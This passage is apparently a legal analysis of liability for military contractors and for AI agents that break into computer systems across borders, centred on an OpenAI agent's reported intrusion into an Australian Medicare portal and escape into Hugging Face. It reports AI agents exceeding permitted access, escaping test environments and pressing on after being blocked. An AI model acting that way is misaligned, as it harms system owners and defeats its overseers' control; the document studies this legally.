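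Silberman reasoned that Congress wanted to keep tort law off the battlefield altogether, because the law's usual aim of discouraging risky behaviour makes little sense in combat. He cited another appeals court's decision to block claims against a defence contractor over the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down by mistake in 1988. The comparison is poor because the navy itself decided to fire on the airliner, whereas nobody in *Saleh* claimed that the army had ordered contractors to abuse prisoners. Judge Merrick Garland made this point about *Saleh* in his dissent, noting that two presidents' administrations had condemned the abuse.

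The D.C. Circuit answered that the victims still had a remedy, because under the Foreign Claims Act the army would compensate detainees with legitimate claims. According to the majority, Saleh had received $5,000.

### *Al Shimari v. CACI*

Other Iraqis had sued CACI in Virginia in 2008, in a case that went through six appeals. They began with 20 claims under the Alien Tort Statute and state tort law, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). Two claims remained at trial, both under the statute: conspiracy to commit torture, and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment.

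The three remaining plaintiffs were Suhail Al Shimari, a school principal; Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, a fruit vendor; and Salah Al-Ejaili, a journalist. A first jury could not agree in the spring of 2024. In November a second jury found CACI liable and awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. No other lawsuit by victims of torture in the wars after September 2001 has reached trial, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represented the plaintiffs (*Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*, 2026).

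The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict by two votes to one on 12 March 2026. CACI argued that American law did not apply to abuses in Iraq. Judge Henry Floyd rejected this because the American-led occupation authority had controlled the country's prisons at the time, and because some of the relevant conduct, including hiring and an attempted cover-up, took place in the United States. He also rejected CACI's claim to the government's immunity because, as Just Security reports, the company never argued that the government had authorised the specific acts. CACI could not rely on *Saleh* because that case concerned claims under state law.

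On 23 June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco*. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement had sued the American technology company for aiding and abetting torture and other abuses, alleging that it built surveillance tools that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that courts may not create new rights to sue over violations of international law. She reasoned that this power belongs to Congress, and that such suits almost always affect foreign policy, which is the responsibility of Congress and the president. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why judges who could hear Blackstone's three offences could not hear others. Barrett replied that lawyers in 1789 thought judges found those claims in existing law rather than creating them.

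The *Al Shimari* plaintiffs tried to fit their case within the claims that remained by comparing CACI's conduct to piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts their argument that the company had pursued profit through cruelty, without any government's authority and beyond the reach of any foreign sovereign. The argument had some basis, since the appeals court had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March. But on 28 August the same three judges withdrew that opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. In the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), Judge Marvin Quattlebaum added that piracy means robbery at sea, that the plaintiffs had never pleaded it, and that their reading would allow every modern human rights claim.

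The judges reversed because the plaintiffs no longer had a right to sue under the statute; they did not fault the jury's view of the evidence. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so the three men can in principle file again, but a state tort claim over events in 2003 would probably be too late.

### What *Cisco* left standing

The Alien Tort Statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court left in place claims that match Blackstone's three offences. The Falun Gong plaintiffs now argue that the statute also lets a federal court hear their claims under state law. Even if they are right, they would still have to win under state law.

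If a contractor's AI agent broke into an embassy's computers in Washington, the embassy could argue that the intrusion violated the rights of ambassadors and was the modern equivalent of the constable's entry into the Dutch ambassador's house. This analogy is closer than the one between torture and piracy, because the victim and the protected interest are the same. Still, Quattlebaum's remark that "workarounds are foreclosed" suggests that some judges would reject it, and the claim would not help a foreign hospital or tax office.

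The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 also survives and contains its own right to sue. The Supreme Court held in *Cisco* that the Act covers a person who "subjects" someone to torture, which may include a person who orders it, but not someone who only assists. Supplying a government with an AI agent that identifies dissidents would therefore not be enough for liability under the Act. The Act also applies only to individuals acting under a foreign nation's authority, so it is of little use against contractors working for the United States.

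Congress could create a new right to sue. Until it does, most foreign victims of an American contractor have to rely on ordinary tort law.

### *Hencely v. Fluor*

Two months before *Cisco*, the Supreme Court made ordinary tort law more useful. Winston Hencely was a 20-year-old American soldier at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. On Veterans Day in 2016, he stopped to question Ahmad Nayeb, who was walking towards a crowd gathered for a race. Nayeb detonated a suicide vest, killing five people and wounding 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries that left him permanently disabled.

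Nayeb was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor. The military required Fluor to hire Afghans wherever possible, and had cleared Nayeb for the job despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But the army's investigation put most of the blame on Fluor. The company was supposed to keep workers like Nayeb in constant view outside their work sites, but instead relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee. It also let him borrow tools he did not need for his work, which he used to make the bomb.

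Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts followed the rule from *Saleh* and ended the case before trial. On 22 April 2026, in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court let it continue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law does not displace state tort claims where the government "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct. The wartime exception protects the military's decisions, so it could shield a contractor only if the conduct fairly counted as the military's own. Like Garland's dissent in *Saleh*, Thomas compared the contract to the air conditioner example in *Boyle*. He also noted that American courts had heard claims about wartime conduct since at least 1804, when the Supreme Court made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship under an order that exceeded the president's authority.

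Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had been in the majority in *Saleh*. Alito argued that the Constitution gives the power to wage war to the federal government alone, so state tort law may not interfere with combat operations. Fluor planned to blame the military, which is immune from suit. A jury might then have to judge the army's decision to employ former Taliban members. Alito also feared that litigants would demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath, and that contractors would hesitate in combat because they were thinking about a future jury.

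These problems are real, and the majority did little to show that trial judges can prevent them. But the dissent's rule would protect the military's authority by excusing a company that had allegedly disobeyed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) notes that Congress has already limited suits against contractors involved in atomic weapons testing and could pass a similar law for combat zones. It adds that the decision overrides the tests other appeals courts had used, including the one in *Saleh*.

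### Foreign victims after *Hencely*

If *Hencely* had been the law in 2009, the plaintiffs in *Saleh* could probably have gone to trial. By April 2026, however, the only claims left in *Al Shimari* were under the Alien Tort Statute.

Hencely was an American suing in a state where two of Fluor's subsidiaries were located, and both sides relied on that state's law. A foreign victim may have more trouble finding an American court with authority over the company and establishing which law applies. The company can also argue that the courts of the country where the harm occurred are better placed to hear the case.

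Even if an American court keeps the case, it may not apply American tort law. South Carolina, for instance, normally applies the law of the place of injury. Alito warned that Hencely's claim might fall under Afghan law as it stood in 2016, and that Afghanistan's civil code covers fault, causation and shared liability in about a sentence each. Thomas replied that American courts have long applied foreign law. Some have applied it, including Iraqi law, in suits against military contractors. Foreign law can still disadvantage victims, since the contractor may also try to invoke local immunities. An Iraqi suing over events in 2007 could expect the company to cite Order 17, the occupation authority's decree that exempted contractors from Iraqi legal process.

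When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, it is also harder to say where the injury took place. A Kenyan police force may keep its records on a server in Ireland, and the people in those records may live in several other countries. Judges would probably look first to Kenya, where the force has to deal with the consequences, but a company could argue for Irish law if that suited it better.

### Authorised and unauthorised conduct

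The American defences and the international rules of attribution both depend on whose act caused the harm. A contractor that disobeys its instructions loses its best defence in an American court, but the state may still be responsible under international law, because Articles 5 and 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility cover a company that misuses public powers.

| | The contractor in an American court | The government's state under international law |
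|---|---|---|
| **The government authorised the conduct** | Usually has a defence, if the government had the power to authorise it | Responsible, if the conduct broke one of its obligations |
| **The government did not authorise the conduct** | Can be liable under ordinary tort law | Also responsible if the company was using public powers and the conduct broke an obligation; otherwise probably not |

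Victims can be worse off when a government orders the harm than when a contractor causes it by disobeying. If the American government approved the conduct, the contractor has a defence and the government has immunity, which Congress kept for claims arising in foreign countries. The victim's government would have to take up the matter with the United States. If the contractor disobeyed, the victim can sue it for damages, and the victim's government may still be able to claim against the United States.

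Under *Yearsley*, the defence for authorised conduct applies only if the authority was valid. The navy captain of 1804 had to pay even though he was following orders. A contractor could likewise be liable if its agency told it to do something that Congress had forbidden. A breach of international law alone is less certain to make the authority invalid in an American court.

The contractor may also have to pay for harm that others helped cause. Alito noted that under South Carolina law Fluor could owe all of Hencely's compensation even if the military was partly to blame. CACI had tried to make the United States reimburse it for any damages, but in March the Fourth Circuit held that the government was immune from that claim as well.

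### When the agent departs from its instructions

Suppose again that the State Department is the customer in the contractor case. The contract allows the visa company's AI agent to consult only databases on an approved list, but the agent breaks into a foreign police force's system anyway. The company cannot use the wartime exception, because this is peacetime border control, so it would have to rely on *Yearsley* and *Boyle*.

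If the agent disobeyed, a court would examine the conduct of the company and its staff, not the agent's. The agent's disobedience would therefore not by itself put the company in Fluor's position. How far the company and its staff departed from the government's instructions depends on who made the decisions about the agent.

If the company chose the model, set its permissions and monitored it, the comparison with Fluor is close. The police force could argue that the company failed to supervise the agent, gave it network tools it did not need, and kept using it after earlier intrusions, none of which the department ordered. The department's knowledge that the agent was risky and its approval of the agent's use would not matter much, because the military knew about Nayeb's past and approved his employment, and that did not protect Fluor from a claim that it had failed to watch him.

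If the department itself specified the model, its settings and its internet access, and the company followed those specifications exactly, the case looks more like *Boyle*, which concerned a helicopter. Even though the agent broke its instructions, the company would have a good defence if a court extended *Boyle* from equipment to a service like this one. It would still have to show that it had warned the department of any dangers that only the company knew about. The defence would fail if its engineers had seen the agent break into databases during tests and did not tell the department.

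### Whether broad permission counts as authorisation

Government customers will often give an agent a goal and leave the method open, since that is much of the reason for using one. The visa contract might require the company to "establish each applicant's criminal record" without specifying how. The company could then argue that the department had authorised whatever the task required.

Under most of these cases, a contractor is not protected when the government leaves the method to it. In *Boyle*'s air-conditioner example, the government specifies the result but not the means, and the manufacturer remains liable for the means it chooses. In *Menocal*, the trial judge refused to treat a contract to run a detention centre as authority for work rules that GEO had developed itself. Even *Saleh*, the decision most favourable to contractors, made an exception for contracts that describe the work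 only by its "required results". Silberman reasoned that the military cannot have operational control over a contractor if it lets the contractor decide how to do the job.

*Yearsley* is the company's best precedent, because the government in that case did not have to authorise washing away the farm explicitly. But the contract specified the dikes, and this was the expected result of building them. A company could use this reasoning if the department had asked for records that it knew the foreign police would not share, since a judge might then find that the department had implicitly authorised a break-in. Most visa contracts would not fit that description, since an agent can lawfully check many records or report that it found none.

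Officials could also authorise break-ins after the contract begins. Suppose the company sends the department a monthly log of every system the agent entered. If an official with authority over the contract reads about the intrusions and writes back "continue", the company can say it was following instructions, at least from that date. If the official doesn't reply, the company has weaker evidence, because the official may not have opened the log and failing to object is not the same as giving an order. The company's lawyers would still demand the department's emails and question its staff, much as Alito predicted would happen with the army.

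These distinctions matter less in a claim between governments. Visa screening is a public power, so the intrusion is attributable to the United States in all of these situations. If the agent instead kept spare-parts records under a broad instruction, the company alone would probably be liable.

A contract that sets only a broad goal leaves the company liable for the agent's methods, so a careful company would ask the department to approve in writing each kind of system the agent may enter. If the department agreed to intrusions abroad, the company would have a much better defence in an American court. But if the foreign government ever obtained the document, it would have proof that the United States had approved the intrusions.

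## Holding the AI company itself liable across borders

Australia could sue OpenAI over the laboratory case under ordinary tort law, which is still available despite the end of human rights claims under the Alien Tort Statute. OpenAI does not have a foreign state's immunity. It also could not argue, as military contractors often can, that it did what the government ordered, because its agent was doing the company's own research when it entered the Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. But the claim would cross a border, and judges developed the law of negligence mainly for injuries and damaged property, and the agent caused neither.

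### Which court, and which country's law

OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a California court has authority over it for almost any claim. A foreign government can sue there too. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let India, Iran and the Philippines bring antitrust claims against American drug companies. Because OpenAI is a group of companies, the claimant has to pick the right defendants. In Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an unrelated California case, the plaintiff sued four Delaware entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

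Australia could also sue in its own courts, whose rules let a claimant serve papers on a foreign company over a tort that happened in Australia or caused damage there. OpenAI could ask the judge to decline the case, but it would have to show that Australia was a clearly inappropriate place to hear it, which is difficult when both the agency and the damage are Australian.

Which law the court would apply is less certain. An Australian judge applies the law of the place where the tort happened, and Australia's High Court has used different facts to decide where that is. In 1990 it treated an accountant's negligence as happening in Missouri, where he did the work, although Australian companies bore the loss. In 2002 it held that an American publisher had defamed a Melbourne businessman in Victoria, where people downloaded the article, although the server was in New Jersey. If OpenAI's staff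 had set up the training run in California, the company would rely on the 1990 case to argue that California law applies. A California judge would instead compare each place's interest in applying its own law.

The choice of law can affect how much the victim recovers. Suppose a contractor helped OpenAI set up the agent's environment and has since gone bankrupt. California law would generally let Australia collect all its economic losses from OpenAI. Under the Australian states' proportionate liability rules, OpenAI might owe only its own share.

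### Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in

In a negligence claim, Australia would have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Legal experts in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil suits over rogue agents to depend on negligence and on whether the harm was foreseeable.

OpenAI would probably reply that nobody could have predicted this break-in. But in negligence only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out. In one case it cites, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. In 1963 the House of Lords held that he could recover damages because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable,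 even if an explosion was not. For OpenAI, the kind of harm would be a break-in by an agent trying to finish a task.

By late 2026 any leading laboratory would have struggled to call that unforeseeable. On 30 July Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, advised that the central issue was when an agent would go rogue, not whether. For an intrusion in June, though, much depends on what OpenAI's own staff had seen. The US government could say it had little warning, but the company had its own test records.

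Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September over the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that the company knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The blogger seldo adds, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting such behaviour. Neither point proves what staff knew on 19 June, but a court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records.

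A claimant must also identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Toby Walsh, the AI scientist who wants OpenAI prosecuted, told Information Age that the solution can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have stopped the agent, but it would also have made researching medical spending hard. A judge would more likely consider less drastic measures, such as a list of permitted sites or an alarm for when an agent starts sending commands to someone else's server. OpenAI would struggle to argue that such measures were too expensive.

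### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, removes one possible defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Baker Botts' *When AI Agents Misbehave* concludes that a company can no longer argue that it lacked control over its agent's decisions.

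AB 316 still lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care and had no reason to expect a break-in. The statute also creates no new right to sue. Its practical effect may be small, since judges can reject the argument that an AI acted on its own without a statute telling them to. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

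LASST's suit against OpenAI will test AB 316. LASST's lawyers allege that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused someone or something to access them, in breach of California's computer crime statute. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that they cite AB 316 to preempt the objection that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

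AB 316 may stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but a plaintiff must still prove that someone at the company had the knowledge that the computer crime statute requires. The statute also gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computers or data, so LASST must explain why it may sue over a break-in at another organisation. Australia could sue as the owner of the Medicare portal, but would have the same difficulty proving knowledge.

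### Which losses a court would compensate

The Medicare agent deleted nothing, so Australia's loss is mainly the cost of finding out what happened. Staff at Services Australia spent several days checking OpenAI's report, and analysts worked on it overnight, according to Information Age. The government's taskforce and rapid review also cost money, but a court would probably not make OpenAI pay for them because ministers chose to set them up.

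Lawyers call this pure economic loss because it doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are reluctant to award it in negligence, since one mistake could then lead to endless claims. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area.

Australian law is somewhat more generous. In 1999 the High Court ruled in favour of potato growers after a company had supplied diseased seed to a farm near theirs. Their own crops were healthy, but they lost the right to sell in Western Australia because of the outbreak. The judges gave weight to the company's knowledge of the risk and to the growers' inability to protect themselves. OpenAI would argue that a server's owner, unlike the growers, can protect itself by fixing its software.

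California's computer crime statute fits the loss better, because it expressly covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered or deleted anything. Australia would then have to choose between a claim under the statute, which requires knowledge, and a negligence claim, which requires only carelessness but may not cover the loss.

The federal hacking law does not solve this problem. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes the law's civil right of action as a possible route for victims who allege recklessness or foreseeable harm. But Congress excluded claims for negligent software design, and OpenAI would describe Australia's complaint as such a claim.

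Patients would have had claims of their own if the agent had copied their files. Since June 2025, people in Australia have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy, but only if the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly.

### The UK statement and what it leaves open

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of judges, lawyers and industry experts, published a legal statement on harm from AI. It concluded that English law can deal with such harm through contract, negligence and product liability, without a special regime (Clyde & Co, *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments*, 2026). The statement is not binding, and *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, limits it to harm that nobody caused deliberately. Two days after the statement was published, OpenAI's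 models found the flaw that let them out of their test environment and, soon afterwards, into Hugging Face.

The English rules on vicarious liability, which make an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even if the employer was careful, are hard to apply to AI agents. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists this among the less straightforward issues. Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by another legal person, and an AI agent is not one. If a human researcher at OpenAI had hacked the portal in the course of the job, the company could have been liable without any fault of its own. Because an agent did it, the victim has to prove that someone at the company was careless. Companies that replace staff with agents may therefore leave victims worse off.

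The final statement expanded on non-delegable duties, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). A company that owes such a duty remains liable even if it gives the work to someone else. A hospital, for example, remains liable when it uses an outside clinic to treat its patients. But these duties usually come from an existing relationship, and OpenAI had none with the owner of a server that its agent happened to find.

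According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce also found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. The finding does not settle how many break-ins must happen before another counts as foreseeable. It also gives little protection to a developer that runs the agent itself, because the harm is then not downstream.

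### The EU's revised product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a victim must prove that a product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Blycha and colleagues note that judges must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

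The directive would still do almost nothing for a European government in Australia's position. It compensates only natural persons, and only for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for such purposes at all. A French health agency therefore could not claim for its server. A French patient also could not claim if the AI agent copied a medical file without damaging it, because the directive does not cover privacy violations or pure economic loss on their own.

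OpenAI could add that the agent in the Medicare case ran on an internal model that the company had never put on the European market. If a product sold in France had the same fault and deleted a family's photographs, the family would have a much stronger claim.

Other victims in Europe have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases but abandoned it in 2025.

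### Developer, deployer and user

OpenAI both built and ran the Medicare agent, so it cannot blame another company for either decision. Other cases often involve several parties. Suppose a Danish pension fund rents an agent from an American developer, an employee asks it to find out what competitors charge, and the agent breaks into a Belgian insurer's server.

| Party | What it controlled | Likely claim | Its best answer |
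|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards and warnings | Careless or defective design, or failure to warn | The fund gave the agent access that the developer had advised against |
| Deployer (the fund) | The agent's permissions and monitoring | Careless supervision | The developer had hidden earlier break-ins |
| User (the employee) | The request | Negligence, for which the fund would usually pay | The request was lawful and ordinary |

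A design claim against the developer might rest on missing safeguards or on the lack of human approval for high-stakes actions. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. The fund and the developer can agree by contract which of them bears the cost, but that contract does not bind the insurer, which can sue both.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, warn that an agent's autonomy can let the user, the deployer and the developer all escape liability. The user can argue that the request was too general to show intent, the deployer that it did not supervise each step, and the developer that it sold a general tool with many lawful uses. They propose that courts examine how the agent operated. Its pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard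 of care. Courts would then trace these characteristics back to the people who shaped them.

The safety features are good evidence of what people wanted, because people chose them, but an agent's pursuit of a goal is much weaker evidence. The Medicare agent kept looking for data after one agency's systems had blocked it, but no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to break in.

### Finding out whose agent it was

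Victims cannot sue until they know whom to sue, and they may not find out if the developer says nothing. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but did not learn that OpenAI was responsible until the following week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Cohen and colleagues recount that Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during security tests, and that two of the organisations had not noticed. Services Australia also learned of its intrusion from the company responsible.

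The problem could get worse because, as *How to Count AIs* explains, agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be several running on different models. The article distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human or company, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another. Thin identity would be enough for Australia's claim, because OpenAI would owe the same amount whichever copy entered the portal. Thick identity matters more for deciding which agents to shut down.

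The article's solution to both problems is an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property and victims could sue it, but its owners could leave it with too little money to pay them. Lawmakers would need to require insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

Victims who know whose agent harmed them still need its records. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and every execution trace from the agents. OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A claimant in a California court can demand relevant records. If Australia sued in its own courts, it could ask an American federal court to order OpenAI to produce evidence for that case.

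### Proving intent or knowledge in a criminal case

The Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie suggests that a relevant federal offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, though he does not say whether OpenAI committed it. A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant caused the access, intended to do so, and knew it was unauthorised.

Causation should be fairly easy to prove, because conduct that substantially contributes to the access is enough, and people at OpenAI set the agent to work. Their being abroad does not matter, since the offence covers foreign conduct with results in Australia. But someone would have had to intend the access, or be aware that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Knowing that one run in thousands might go wrong is far from enough.

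Under Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors can also prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. This approach would suit a case against a company that kept discovering break-ins and changed nothing. It is harder to apply to an intrusion that OpenAI apparently did not know about until August. Even if prosecutors succeeded, the maximum fine for a company would have been only about A$200,000.

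Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Services Australia would not say whether it would pursue the matter with law enforcement. No charge or police referral had become public by early December, and the Guardian has reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties.

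American prosecutors would have a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues argue that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may cover a company that tests a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside world, because one of the Act's offences requires only recklessness. But that recklessness concerns the damage, and prosecutors must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without permission.

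Their best precedent has the same weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across a network and crashed computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not meant to cause damage. But Morris had designed his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it did not intend its agent to enter the Medicare portal.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases against people who use AI. The order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what they must prove. Legislators could make proof easier by creating an offence of failing to take reasonable precautions, as Australia's rapid review recommended.

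The gap could widen if agents start hiring people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that recruits workers through online platforms and gives each a small part of a crime. The workers may not know what they are helping with, and the agent cannot have criminal intent. Prosecutors would then have to look to the user or the developer, who may not have intended the crime either.

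### California's suit and the European investigations

A public authority can sometimes act without proving a loss of its own. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from its risky practices. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

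OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack. His first point could hurt the company, because a problem every laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The improvements may help persuade a judge that some of Bonta's requests are no longer necessary.

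A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or an open road. In 2017 a California appeals court applied this idea to companies that had promoted lead paint for homes despite knowing its dangers. Other courts have been more cautious, and in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over the marketing of opioids. OpenAI can argue that its agents harmed one company, not the public. Bonta answers that the same practices put critical infrastructure at risk. Australia would receive no money if he won, though the evidence might help it with a claim of its own.

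The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face attack and the intrusions by Anthropic's models, not the Medicare portal. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

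The EU could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic under the AI Act in December, though a decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Neither company has commented publicly on the planned cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the agents reached other organisations' servers. The companies could reply that "testing in real-world conditions" refers to planned trials, not to an escape. Their reading has support in the Act's definition, but it would exempt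 the tests that went most badly wrong.

### Enforcing a judgment or fine abroad

If Australia won in California, it could enforce the judgment against OpenAI's assets there. If it won in an Australian court instead, a California court would first have to recognise the judgment, because the two countries have no treaty on enforcing each other's judgments. A California statute generally requires the state's courts to recognise a foreign award of money if the foreign court was fair and had authority over the defendant. Australia could also try to collect from any money that OpenAI holds in Australia or that customers there owe it.

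Fines are harder to enforce abroad. The California statute excludes them, in line with a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825: "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." To collect a fine, an Australian or European regulator therefore depends on the company's local assets and its wish to keep doing business there. These give it considerable leverage over OpenAI, but little over a small developer with no customers or property in the country where its agent did harm.

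### Strict liability or negligence

Under strict liability, a company would pay for the harm its agent did even if the company had been careful. Some scholars support this rule, arguing that agents are abnormally dangerous, like explosives or wild animals, that deployers should bear the risks of an activity they profit from, and that victims have no practical way to protect themselves. Courts have not widely accepted this view, according to AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability.

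The law on animals shows what difference the choice makes. Traditionally, someone who kept a wolf paid for any harm it did, whereas a careful dog owner paid only if they already knew the dog was dangerous. The Harvard Gazette (2026) interviewed the creator of a "Canine Agentic Framework", which compares AI agents to a Pomeranian or a wolf. If the rule for dogs applied, OpenAI might have argued in June 2026 that it did not know its agent was dangerous, but it could hardly have argued this after July.

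Negligence may be enough, partly because courts can expect more precautions of laboratories as they learn more about their agents. Australia's High Court made a similar choice in 1994, when it replaced strict liability for dangerous things that escape from someone's land with negligence, under which the standard of care rises with the danger. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability could hold back the use of agents if companies have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

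Negligence works less well when the company holds nearly all the evidence. A foreign victim may spend far more on proving what happened inside a laboratory than it lost in the intrusion. Even careful companies will cause some harm. If only one training run in a hundred million led to a break-in, a laboratory with billions of runs would still cause dozens of break-ins, and a court might find that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1980 that a negligence rule encourages people to act carefully but gives them little reason to do less of a risky activity, because they don't pay for the accidents that happen despite their care.

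Strict liability would not help much if it left out the victim's actual loss, as the EU directive would for a government agency. A narrow rule would help more. It could require whoever runs an agent that enters a system without permission to pay the owner the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing the system, up to a fixed limit, whether or not anyone was careless. The limit would make the risk easier to insure. Claims for larger losses could still require proof of negligence, since a company facing a claim for hundreds of millions should be able to argue that it took proper care. Under such a rule, Australia could have billed OpenAI for its own staff's time without having to prove what anyone at the company knew in June.
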